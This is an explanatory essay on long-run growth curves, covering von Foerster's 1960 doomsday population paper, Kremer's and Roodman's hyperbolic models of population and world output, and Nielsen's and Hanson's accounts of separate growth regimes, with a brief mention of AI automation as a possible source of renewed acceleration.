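# When One Growth Curve May Be Fitted to Eras with Different Causes

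## What it means to fit one growth curve to several eras

A growth curve is a formula that gives the size of something, such as a population, an economy or the power of computers, at each date. Forecasters who study the very long run often fit a single curve to all their data, which may span foraging, farming and industry, or several generations of machines. If every era grew for the same underlying reason, the curve describes one process and may be worth extending into the future. Otherwise, it may only connect data from different processes, which gives little reason to expect future growth to follow it. Forecasts of explosive economic growth, including the growth that advanced AI might bring, often depend on whether the eras shared a cause.

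### The doomsday paper of 1960

The best-known curve of this kind comes from population studies. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted one curve to them by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. The curve reached infinity late in 2026, and its typical gap from the estimates was about 7%, which is close for figures that are partly guesswork.

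With the constants that *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) lists, the formula gives population as 179 billion divided by T^0.99, where T is the number of years left before the date 2026.87. The exponent is so close to 1 that dividing by T alone gives nearly the same result.

For decades the real population ran ahead of the curve. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, dates the arrival of four billion people to 1974 and of eight billion to 2022. The formula gives about 1980 and 2004, so the first milestone came six years early and the second eighteen years late. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday. The curve then overtook it, and the gap grew quickly. For the middle of 2023 the formula gives about 54 billion people, while the World Bank series that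 Yakovenko (2025) used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* gives 8.06 billion. On 13 November 2026 the world held about 8.3 billion people, according to the United Nations figure that DeGeurin (2026) reported a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

Writers disagree about when the curve failed. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure from 1960; *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates it from the late 1970s; Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, from the 1990s; and Yakovenko from about 2000. Much of the disagreement goes away once the growth rate and the population level are considered separately. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1994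 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk notes, and was about 1% by 2020. But population was above the curve in the 1970s, so its growth could lag for years before its level fell below the curve. The level still matched the curve in 1994, a quarter of a century after the growth rate had started to fall.

The immediate cause was a fall in births, part of what demographers call the demographic transition. By Hart's figures, women had about five children each in 1960 and have about 2.2 now, and births per thousand people have dropped from 32 to 16. Von Foerster and his co-authors had said that a stable population would require halving the birth rate. The population has not stabilised yet, because people also live longer, but the estimates Hart reports show it peaking at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

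### Whether the authors meant it

Many readers took the prediction literally. Time magazine reported it in 1960 as the work of a man with "earnest and scholarly equations", and in 2026 DeGeurin judged it "dead wrong". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that a literal reading misses a joke. Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster and remembers two aims: to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to urge people to limit their numbers before the planet limited them.

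The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and could not settle whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical parlour trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and in public he "never broke character". He once wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, then had to rewrite it when he learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke. However, his reply to a woman in Nova Scotia who had written to him about forced pregnancies suggests that he thought the problem was real. He promised her he would use what influence he had to support women's control over their own bodies.

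The exact day was certainly chosen as a joke. Yakovenko points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit gave the date an error of five and a half years either way, so von Foerster and his colleagues could have picked almost any day in a decade. Roodman (2020), who tries to model the whole history of the world economy in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that they fixed the date informally and fitted the other constants around it.

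The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional: the number of people heads for infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists the authors' 1962 reply to critics under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what follows from an assumption, and a forecast asserts that it will happen. If the paper made only a projection, nothing in it was false, since the condition failed. But the authors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that Napoleon, with the evidence of his day, could have done it to within thirty. They relied on the trend more than a pure projection allows. The condition is also ambiguous, because "as it has grown" could mean at the same rate or by the same rule.

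### The growth equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot meant the same rule. In the notation that Roodman uses, with y for the size of the population or economy, the rule is:

growth rate = s × y^B

The growth rate here is proportional, as in "2% a year". The constant s sets the general pace, and B, the scale exponent, sets how strongly size feeds back into growth.

If B is zero, y^B equals 1 at any size, so the proportional growth rate is constant at s. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. The quantity gets very large but is finite at every date.

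If B is above zero, a bigger y grows at a faster proportional rate, which makes y bigger still. This is hyperbolic growth. To see why it reaches infinity at a finite date, follow the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Its rate of change is −B × y^(−B−1) times the rate of change of y, and the rate of change of y is s × y^(1+B). Multiply the two and every y cancels, leaving −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line, and a falling straight line hits zero. When it does, y is infinite. Starting from size y₀ at time zero, the solution is:

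y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

and the blow-up comes at time y₀^(−B) / (sB).

Doubling times show the same effect. Each doubling multiplies y^(−B) by 2^(−B), so the next takes 2^(−B) times as long. That factor is one half at B = 1 and about 0.68 at B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). If the first doubling takes 100 years, the rest go as follows.

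| Scale exponent B | First doubling | Next | Next | Next | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.55 | 100 years | 68 | 47 | 32 | about 315 years |
| 1 | 100 years | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 200 years |

So at B = 0.55, infinitely many doublings take about 3.2 times as long as the first doubling. A smaller B makes the total longer, about fifteen times the first doubling at B = 0.1, but the total is finite for any positive B.

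The doomsday curve has a B of about 1.01, since B is one divided by the power 0.99 in its formula. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* reports that later studies with more data put that power between 0.7 and 1, which puts B between 1 and about 1.4. Hart's dates show that growth later stopped following this pattern. Population took 121 years to go from one billion to two, then 48 years to reach four, a steeper drop than B = 1 implies. With B at 1 or more, the next doubling would have taken 24 years or less, but it took 48 again, as B = 0 would give.

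### Regimes, pooling and breaks

A growth regime is a period in which the same causes, related in the same way, drive growth. A structural break is a date at which the process behind a series changes its parameters or form. Pooling means estimating one set of parameters, such as one s and one B, from data that span several possible regimes. Von Foerster and his colleagues pooled two thousand years of data, a span that includes the Industrial Revolution.

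Yakovenko's refit of the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 has both kinds of break, a change of parameters and a change of form. In his account, population first grew exponentially, so slowly that it took almost three thousand years to triple, and after about 3000 BCE its growth began to accelerate gently. Around 1693 the parameters changed. The formula stayed the same, but the population was suddenly adding people about four times as fast. The form changed after 2000, when one divided by population, which had been falling towards zero in a nearly straight line, began to level off.

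The forecast can depend more on where the breaks fall than on anything else. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, while his curve for 1700 to 2000 does so in 2030, close to the original doomsday date. Von Foerster and his co-authors had claimed that the date was stable enough for Elizabeth I of England to have found it to within 110 years. The two analyses use different population estimates and somewhat different formulas, so neither refutes the other outright. But the date shifts by eleven centuries with the choice of data and formula, so an Elizabethan could not have relied on it.

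Researchers who look for breaks also disagree about them. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds three hyperbolic episodes, dated 10,000 to 500 BC, AD 500 to 1200 and AD 1400 to 1950. This dating has no break near 1693, and growth is hyperbolic even in the early millennia that Yakovenko calls exponential. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) instead derive all the regimes from one nonlinear equation. They drop some of its terms to get each of exponential growth, growth that levels off and the doomsday formula. The derivation is elegant, but it doesn't show that the eras share one set of causes. If different terms dominate in different eras, researchers still have to explain what real-world changes made them dominate.

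### Summarising, explaining, extrapolating

People put a pooled curve to three uses, and each asks more of history than the last.

The most modest use of a single curve is to summarise the past. For this the curve only has to pass close to the data, whether or not the eras shared a cause. The 1960 curve did this well, reducing 24 estimates to three numbers with a typical error of 7%. But Yakovenko, Nielsen, and Zaccone and Trachenko all describe the same twelve thousand years with formulas that divide the period differently, so a good summary cannot show which division is right.

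Using the equation to explain the past requires the further assumption that the mechanism it represents operated in every era, and with the same strength. Roodman compares what happens when two separate populations growing at the same rate merge. Under exponential growth, the merged population still grows at that rate, so nobody needs to assume that its members affect one another. With a positive B, growth is hyperbolic and the merged population grows faster than either part did, so something about how its members interact must explain the increase. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested cooperation as the explanation. Animals mostly compete, so crowding slows their growth, but humans communicate and form coalitions against nature, which become stronger with more people.

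For a single B to explain two millennia, that advantage must have worked the same way in Roman times as in the 1950s. Yakovenko doubts that it did, and attributes the jump around 1693 to industry and fossil fuels. If he is right, the pooled B mixes their effect with that of population size. His main evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. This is suggestive but weak, because a larger population would burn more fuel whatever had caused it to grow.

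Extrapolating requires all of that, and also that the relation keep holding at dates and sizes nobody has observed. A forecaster who names no mechanism still assumes that whatever produced the pattern will continue. "Doomsday" extends its curve backwards for fun and puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. It explains that the further back one goes, the less sense it makes to speak of people in communication with one another. It is more confident about the future, arguing that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. Technology has done so up to now, but growth slowed anyway because people had fewer children, which the argument about food did not rule out.

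The world economy is a second case. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) notes that the same method, applied to world output from the year 1 to 1973, yields an "economic doomsday" on 23 July 2005. Even if the record is split into regimes, the forecaster has to assume that the latest one will last. Yakovenko's population curve peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion. The United Nations count is already slightly above that, though he fitted a World Bank series that runs slightly lower. The estimates Hart cites put the peak decades later and about two billion higher.

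Economic historians and AI forecasters disagree about how much can be inferred from one growth curve fitted to several eras, and there are three main positions. The first is that growth has been a single accelerating process, in which greater scale has raised the growth rate by the same rule throughout, so the whole record belongs in one fit. The second is that foraging, farming and industry were separate regimes with different causes, so a curve fitted to all three describes none of them. The third is that a forecaster may pool eras only where an identifiable cause persists from one to the next, and only for the part of growth that this cause drives.

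## The case for a single accelerating process

Fitting one curve to foraging, farming and industry requires a cause that operated in all three eras, and the leading candidate is the spread of ideas. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who were electrical engineers, came close to this explanation when they wrote about human cooperation, but they built no economic model. The economist Michael Kremer built one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, growth accelerates because more people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people.

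### How ideas feed population growth

The mechanism starts from the fact that ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Any number of farmers can copy the design of a plough, even though two of them can't use the same plough at once. So the cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people will use it.

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and since everyone can use all of them, technology improves twice as fast. With A for the level of technology, p for population and g for each person's research productivity:

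growth rate of A = g × p

Kremer holds the amount of land fixed and writes output as A × p^α, where A is technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Output per person is therefore A × p^(α−1), which rises with technology and falls as population grows.

The last step comes from Thomas Malthus. When income per person is above subsistence, population grows, and when it is below, population shrinks. If this happens quickly, income stays at the subsistence level, ȳ, and better technology produces more people instead of richer ones. Setting A × p^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for p gives:

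p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

So population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Kremer puts 1−α, the share of output that goes to land, at about a third, which means that a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Substituting the growth rate of technology gives:

growth rate of p = [g / (1−α)] × p

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with a scale exponent of 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed the curve, and Kremer derived it from assumptions about how people live and invent.

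The exponent of exactly 1 depends on convenient assumptions, so Kremer also works through a more general version due to the economist Charles Jones. Existing technology may make new ideas easier or harder to find, and inventors may help one another or duplicate one another's work. If the yearly addition to technology is g × p^ψ × A^φ, the same substitution gives:

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

The simple model sets ψ and φ to 1, so B is 1. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, φ is 0 and B falls to α, or about two-thirds. Each new idea then makes a smaller proportional difference than the last, but growth is still hyperbolic because the growing number of inventors more than makes up for it.

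Kremer's account does not imply that population becomes infinite. People can have children only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. Above some level of income, families choose to have fewer children, and population growth falls. In this account, the acceleration that sped up population growth also eventually slowed it, so the demographic transition is part of the same process.

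That is a neat answer, but it implies a change of growth regime, because one causal relation changes sign. More income used to lead to more people, and now it leads to fewer births. A single value of B can't represent that reversal, even though a single model can.

### What the population record shows

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Population grew by about 0.0003% a year in the earliest interval and by 2% a year in the 1960s. A straight line fits the relationship between population and its growth rate well. The annual growth rate is about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and the line passes close to zero growth at zero population, as the simple model requires.

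Kremer then estimated the exponent, B, from the data. On data to 1960, before the fall in births, the estimate is 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, so a value of 1 lies almost exactly at the edge of the 95% range. Adding the 1970s and 1980s lowers the estimate to 1.03. Those two fits give long intervals more weight; with equal weights, the estimates are 0.91 for data to 1960 and 1.43 with the later decades included. Kremer advises taking them all "with a grain of salt", since a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well. But all four are many standard errors above zero, and any exponent above zero gives hyperbolic growth.

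The ancient population figures are guesses, but Kremer argues that random errors in them should hide the pattern rather than create it. If one estimate is too low, growth from it to the next looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth, the opposite of the model's prediction. A bias shared by the people who made the estimates would be more serious. However, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote his main source, seem to have pictured history as revolutions followed by plateaus, which would have pushed their guesses away from smooth acceleration.

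Kremer also considers a rival explanation, in which existing technology speeds up further technological progress regardless of population size. To match the population record, φ would have to be about 4. The doubling of technology after the Second World War should then have made technological growth eight times as fast, but nothing close to that happened. World totals can do little more to distinguish between causes, so Kremer also compares regions that rising seas had cut off from one another.

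### Letting shocks carry forward

Roodman keeps the core of Kremer's idea but changes the variable and the statistics. He models gross world product (GWP) instead of population, because output can go into laboratories and machines as well as children and so is a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total at 1990 prices, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Income per person is still only $625 in 1500, so for most of the series GWP is largely population multiplied by a subsistence income.

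The change in statistics addresses a contradiction in the usual method, which adds a random error to a deterministic growth equation for each observation. Suppose Kremer's regression equation, including its error, is exactly right for five-year steps. A plague in the first five years shrinks the population, and under the equation a smaller population grows more slowly over the next five. The plague therefore affects the decade's growth twice, once directly and once through population size, so the error for a ten-year step is more complicated than the error for a five-year step. But the regression assumes the same simple error for every interval, whether it lasts ten years or five thousand, so the equation can't be right for all of them. The mistake probably matters most for extreme outcomes, because early good luck compounds and the regression leaves that out.

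Roodman's remedy is a stochastic differential equation, which adds a small random push at every instant instead of one error per observation. With Y for GWP, it reads:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × Y^(1+B/2) dW

The part in brackets is the ordinary growth equation plus a term, δ, for steady depreciation, such as the loss of knowledge. The random part, dW, is as likely to be positive as negative, and σ sets its size. Each random change alters Y, and growth continues from the new value. An epidemic, or a wheel invented a thousand years early, therefore affects all later growth.

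Roodman chose the odd power of Y in the random term for convenience. Under the simple growth equation, Y^(−B) falls in a straight line. With this power in the random term, Y^(−B) instead follows a random process that financial economists already use and whose probabilities have an exact formula. Roodman can then calculate how likely each observation is, given the one before it, and choose the parameters that make the whole series most likely. But B now governs the size of the shocks as well as the acceleration, and he warns that the fit may misjudge how random history was.

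To compare the two methods, Roodman generated artificial histories with a known B. His method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, compared with 0.136 for the older method. He admits that theory guaranteed his method would be more accurate, since the artificial histories came from his own equation.

Roodman's preferred fit, to 35 observations, gives B as 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations that start from the 2019 economy, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The fitted model puts the chance of no explosion at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible. Both that probability and the range around 2047 depend on the equation being correct.

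### How the explosion date moves

The date depends on which data go in, as Roodman's other fits show.

| Series | Starts in | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP (preferred) | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |
| GWP | 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
| GWP | 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
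| GWP | 1 million BCE | yearly | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |
| Population | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 years |
| GWP per person | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 years |

Using yearly data lowers the estimate of B and delays the projected explosion. Roodman suspects that booms and slumps are responsible, because output tends to fall back after a good year, which looks like slow growth at a high level of GWP. He therefore prefers one observation per decade.

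He starts in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are especially conjectural and because the evolution of language, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. So even the leading advocate of a single curve accepts one structural break and doesn't pool data across it in his preferred fit. The starting date greatly affects the predicted chance of takeoff. An economy that starts in one million BCE has a 98% chance of never taking off in the million-year fit with yearly data, while one that starts in 10,000 BCE is almost certain to take off in the preferred fit.

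The population data include the worldwide fall in births, which presumably explains the fit's late and very uncertain date. The fit's B of 0.56 is also about half of Kremer's estimates, so the lower exponent comes from differences in method and in the years covered, not from the switch to GWP. The fit for income per person deserves little weight because, when Roodman runs it forward from 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

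Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the projected date. When Roodman scaled the whole GWP series down and then up, changing the oldest figures most, the median projected year of the explosion only moved between 2050 and 2043. Recent figures matter more. When he stopped the series in 2000, the explosion came in 2031, so nineteen more years of data pushed the date back by sixteen years. A forecaster would see the date recede by almost a year every year if growth had stopped accelerating, but also during a temporary lull. Either way, the fitted curve overstates current growth. With the preferred parameters, the growth equation gives about 7% a year at the 2019 level of GWP, while GWP in Roodman's series grew by 2.9% that year.

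Trends fitted to earlier periods give equally unstable dates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calculates that the trend from about 0 to 500 CE points to an explosion between 1700 and 2000, the trend from 500 to 1000 points to about 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 points to the late twentieth century. A forecaster can therefore take the acceleration seriously without accepting 2047 as the date of the explosion.

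### Why constant growth needs explaining

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no clear acceleration. Most economists treat that steadiness as normal and would want a special reason to expect anything else. Roodman disagrees and thinks the steadiness itself needs explaining.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) criticizes the model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, which economists still teach as the standard account of growth. The model treats the economy as a factory that combines labour, capital, skills and technology. Some of the output is reinvested in capital and skills, but the modeller sets constant growth rates for labour and technology, and these hold the rest of the economy to constant growth. Roodman argues that Solow thereby built constant growth into the model.

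A small example shows what happens when technology and labour respond to output too. An economy starts with one unit of every input and one unit of output. In every generation, each input gains as many units as the economy produces. After one generation all the inputs have doubled. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. In the next generation each input gains four units and triples to 6, so output rises ninefold to 36. After one more generation, each input is 42 and output is 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have grown exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8.

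Roodman finds the same behaviour in a general version of the model. When every input responds to output, constant growth requires an exact balance among the parameters. With any other combination, the economy normally heads towards infinity or decays. In one pair of simulations, an economy that began with 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills exploded around 1800, while one that began with 0.03107 units of each decayed.

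There is good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, and many economists would raise this as an objection. Roodman applies a method from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to American data for 1930 to 2015 and estimates that each doubling of technology cuts the yield from a given amount of research spending to about an eighth. But his illustrative economy still tends to explode unless each doubling cuts the yield to less than a five-hundredth, because the economy that funds research grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

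Jones has proposed that steady population growth keeps economic growth steady. Roodman replies that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Economic growth held steady despite that decline, so population growth is a poor explanation for its steadiness.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that steady growth requires some input to stop responding to output in the usual way. Population, which supplies the inventors in Kremer's model, did stop responding that way in the twentieth century. A forecaster who expects the old acceleration to return needs a mechanism by which more output again produces more inventors. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) suggests that AI could provide one. If machines can substitute for human labour, an economy can turn output into more workers and inventors without anyone having more children. That is a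 reason to think the acceleration could resume, but it comes from an argument about AI, not from the curve fitted to past growth.

### What an infinite forecast means

The single curve ends in infinite output, which no economy can produce, so its defenders have to explain what that endpoint means. Roodman follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that an infinity in a model shows where something the model left out starts to matter, and he names three such omissions.

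The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that reaches the whole world at once, whereas real inventions arrive in discrete steps and take time to spread. These delays rule out infinite output but still allow output to become enormous. The model also fixes the rates at which people invest, though people would surely change their behaviour in an economy that was doubling every year. Nature is a third consideration, since production uses up energy and resources.

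Roodman added a stock of natural resources to his simulated economy. The stock slowly replenishes itself, and production depletes it. The explosion came about a thousand years earlier because the growing stock helped production at first. The boom then used up the resources, and output crashed to zero.

He concludes that the infinity is a sign of instability. An economy whose growth rate rises with its size tends to move away from any steady path, and it may shoot upwards, most likely through AI, or collapse. This claim is easier to defend than a specific date for the infinity, but it predicts much less. Either a boom or a crash would fit it, and a few more decades of steady growth would hardly refute it.

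### The appeal to simplicity

Roodman's four-parameter equation closely follows twelve thousand years of output, and the actual series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. He argues that declaring a complete break between eras risks "multiplying entities without necessity". Similarly, Kremer argued in 1993 that a series of particular events might explain the record just as well, but that there was little reason to prefer this explanation to a simple model that already had economic theory behind it.

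Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the argument in terms of probability. A model with three exponential eras needs a growth rate for each era and a date for each change. Its supporters are unsure of all these numbers, so they have to spread their belief over many combinations. Even if the two kinds of model start out equally plausible, any particular three-era model therefore starts out less probable than a particular hyperbola, and it has to fit the data better to become as probable.

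Outside knowledge can reduce the penalty. If archaeologists already know roughly when farming began, a forecaster doesn't have to search the GWP series for that date, so including it adds little to the penalty. Simplicity is also a reason to prefer a model only when its rivals fit about equally well, and Roodman's tests show that growth was above his model's predictions in the nineteenth century and below them in recent decades. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* also questions the mechanism, arguing that Kremer's model probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

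Growth could still accelerate even if no single curve describes it. Roodman points out that even Robin Hanson's model, which adds up separate exponential modes, implies ever-faster growth if the sequence of modes continues.

### Nielsen's claim that nothing took off

Kremer and Roodman allow that the Industrial Revolution may have been an unusual burst within a longer trend. Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, denies that it changed the path of output at all. He is arguing against the economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory, which divides history into a stagnant Malthusian regime, a short transition and a modern regime of sustained growth. *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs* (2016) makes the same case against Galor's two proposed takeoffs, around 1750 in developed regions and around 1900 in the rest.

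Nielsen plots one divided by GDP. If B is 1, a hyperbola becomes a falling straight line, and a takeoff would appear as a sudden downward bend. The plot for world GDP is nearly straight through the Industrial Revolution, and so is the plot for Western Europe, where a bend should be easiest to see. Nielsen concludes that it makes no sense to cut a straight line into pieces and assign a different mechanism to each.

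Any hyperbola looks flat and then nearly vertical on an ordinary chart, so a hockey-stick shape is not evidence of a takeoff. Plotting 1/GDP turns a hyperbola into a straight line, but a straight line isn't evidence that a single mechanism drove growth. Coal and factories could have taken over just as older sources of growth were running out, without bending the line. The plot also makes changes look smallest in the industrial era, where the question is most interesting. A doubling of GDP from $1 trillion to $2 trillion moves the line only a tenth as far as a doubling from $100 billion to $200 billion.

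Nielsen also finds breaks in population growth. He identifies three hyperbolic episodes in world population and reports that the constant setting the pace of growth was 6.5 times as large before 500 BC as after AD 500. In Africa, he finds a fourfold acceleration around 1870, which he connects with colonisation.

Nielsen's GDP lines also break at the modern end. They plot the reciprocal of GDP, so they reach zero when output becomes infinite, in about 1979 for the world and 1932 for Western Europe. By his account, both economies had begun to fall behind their hyperbolas in the early 1900s, and world GDP grew almost exponentially from 1965 to 2003. So even Nielsen, who most firmly denies that industry started a new regime, finds that growth left the hyperbola in the twentieth century, and a forecast has to start from the growth that followed.

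## The case for separate growth regimes

The nearly exponential growth that Nielsen finds after 1965 is hard to reconcile with a hyperbola. It is less surprising if history consists of separate growth regimes, each with its own typical rate. On this view, growth sped up twice, when farming overtook foraging and when industry overtook farming, and its causes changed both times.

### Hanson's growth modes

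Economists often model a single period of history as exponential growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, models the whole human past as a series of such periods. Hanson revised the paper in May and October 2000. The May revision uses 54 estimates of world output, from 2 million BC to the end of the twentieth century. The economist Brad DeLong compiled most of them, inferring ancient output from population. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with two newer ones, about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

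Hanson's first model adds exponentials together:

world output = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term has a size, c, and a doubling time, D, and all of them grow from the beginning. A fast term that starts tiny makes no visible difference to the total for a long time, then overtakes the slower terms and determines how fast the total grows. The total's growth rate never exceeds that of the fastest term, so output stays finite at every date.

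Hanson fitted the model by least squares on the logarithm of output, so that a 10% error counts as much in 5000 BC as in 1950. Four terms, with doubling times of about 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, give an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, has an average error of 10%.

The 58-year term doesn't match any obvious era. It is the largest term only from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson thinks its job is to slow down the change from farming to industry, which a plain sum makes too abrupt. Without it the fit is visibly worse. So he tried another way of joining the terms, which lets each transition be sudden or gradual. Two terms x and y combine as:

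C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function and normally use it to describe how easily one input can replace another. When a is 1, it is a plain sum. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two terms' growth rates, and the weight on the newer term is y^a / (x^a + y^a). When a is very large, nearly all the weight is on the larger term, so growth switches abruptly as the new term overtakes the old one. As a approaches zero, the switch takes longer and longer, because the two weights stay close together even when one term is far bigger than the other.

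Three exponentials joined in this way fit with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the previous mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | 0.094 |

The powers determine how long each transition lasts. The weight on farming climbs from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or between two and three of farming's doubling times. The weight on industry makes the same climb in about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234. That is fewer years but nearly seventy of industry's doubling times, so the industrial transition is far more gradual relative to the growth it brings.

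Hanson reads a power above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, and a power below 1 as a sign that the two helped each other. Farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with improved tools.

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, far above anything the world economy has achieved. Hanson attributes the difference to the transition being only half finished. But the fitted values imply that growth in 2019 should have been between 5% and 6%, while Roodman's series shows 2.9%. Part of the gap may come from DeLong (1998), which multiplied output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods, a step DeLong called somewhat arbitrary. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which probably includes this adjustment, but over two centuries the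 adjustment adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year. Recent growth has therefore been slower than both Hanson's preferred model and Roodman's model predict.

Later versions keep the three modes but change some of the numbers. In the abstract of Hanson's later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, each mode is still about a hundred times as fast as the last, but the doubling time of a possible next mode falls from weeks to days. In 2008 Hanson restated the argument for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with doubling times of about 250,000, 900 and 15 years. The farming figure hardly changes between versions, but the one for industry can more than double, depending on how one joins the industrial mode to the farming mode.

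Hanson also refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and compared their predictions for the next century with the actual 37-fold growth in world output. The four-term sum predicts 35-fold growth. The CES version, which Hanson prefers, predicts only 22-fold growth, because it delays industry's takeover to 2060. The test is a little too easy for both models, since Hanson chose their form knowing how the twentieth century had gone.

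### What the better fit is worth

Each of Hanson's models has eight parameters. The sum has four sizes and four doubling times, and the CES version has three of each plus two powers. A hyperbola has three (a date, a scale and a power), or two if the power is fixed in advance, and Hanson doesn't specify which kind he fitted. Extra parameters always reduce the error, and he applies no penalty for them. If the 54 errors were independent, five or six extra parameters would not normally cut the error from 10% to under 2%, but they aren't independent, since Hanson notes that the remaining errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

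The hyperbola he tested was also easy to reject. It reaches infinity in 2004, so it is almost vertical by 2000 and must miss the latest figures badly. Roodman's version, in which random shocks feed into later growth, can more easily accommodate a half-century of slow growth. In the discussion that followed *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano reports fitting curves to artificial histories generated by random growth models. Two unrelated curves joined together often looked like a good fit, even though the process that generated the data had no break.

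The evidence for steady growth among hunters is even thinner. Hanson has only two population estimates before 10,000 BC. If the population in 10,000 BC was about four million, it had doubled about every 220,000 years between the two earlier estimates and every 250,000 years from the second estimate to 10,000 BC. Those rates are consistent with one exponential, but three points rule out few other curves. Hanson relies on anthropologists who reviewed the genetic evidence and concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth.

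### What drove growth in each era

The fit alone therefore can't establish that the eras were separate regimes, and much depends on whether their causes differed. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why nobody started it earlier. He also suggests that the industrial mode may really be a scientific one. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Hanson suspects that networks of specialists began to spread knowledge in a way that neighbours passing on seeds and tools could not, though he considers the evidence weak.

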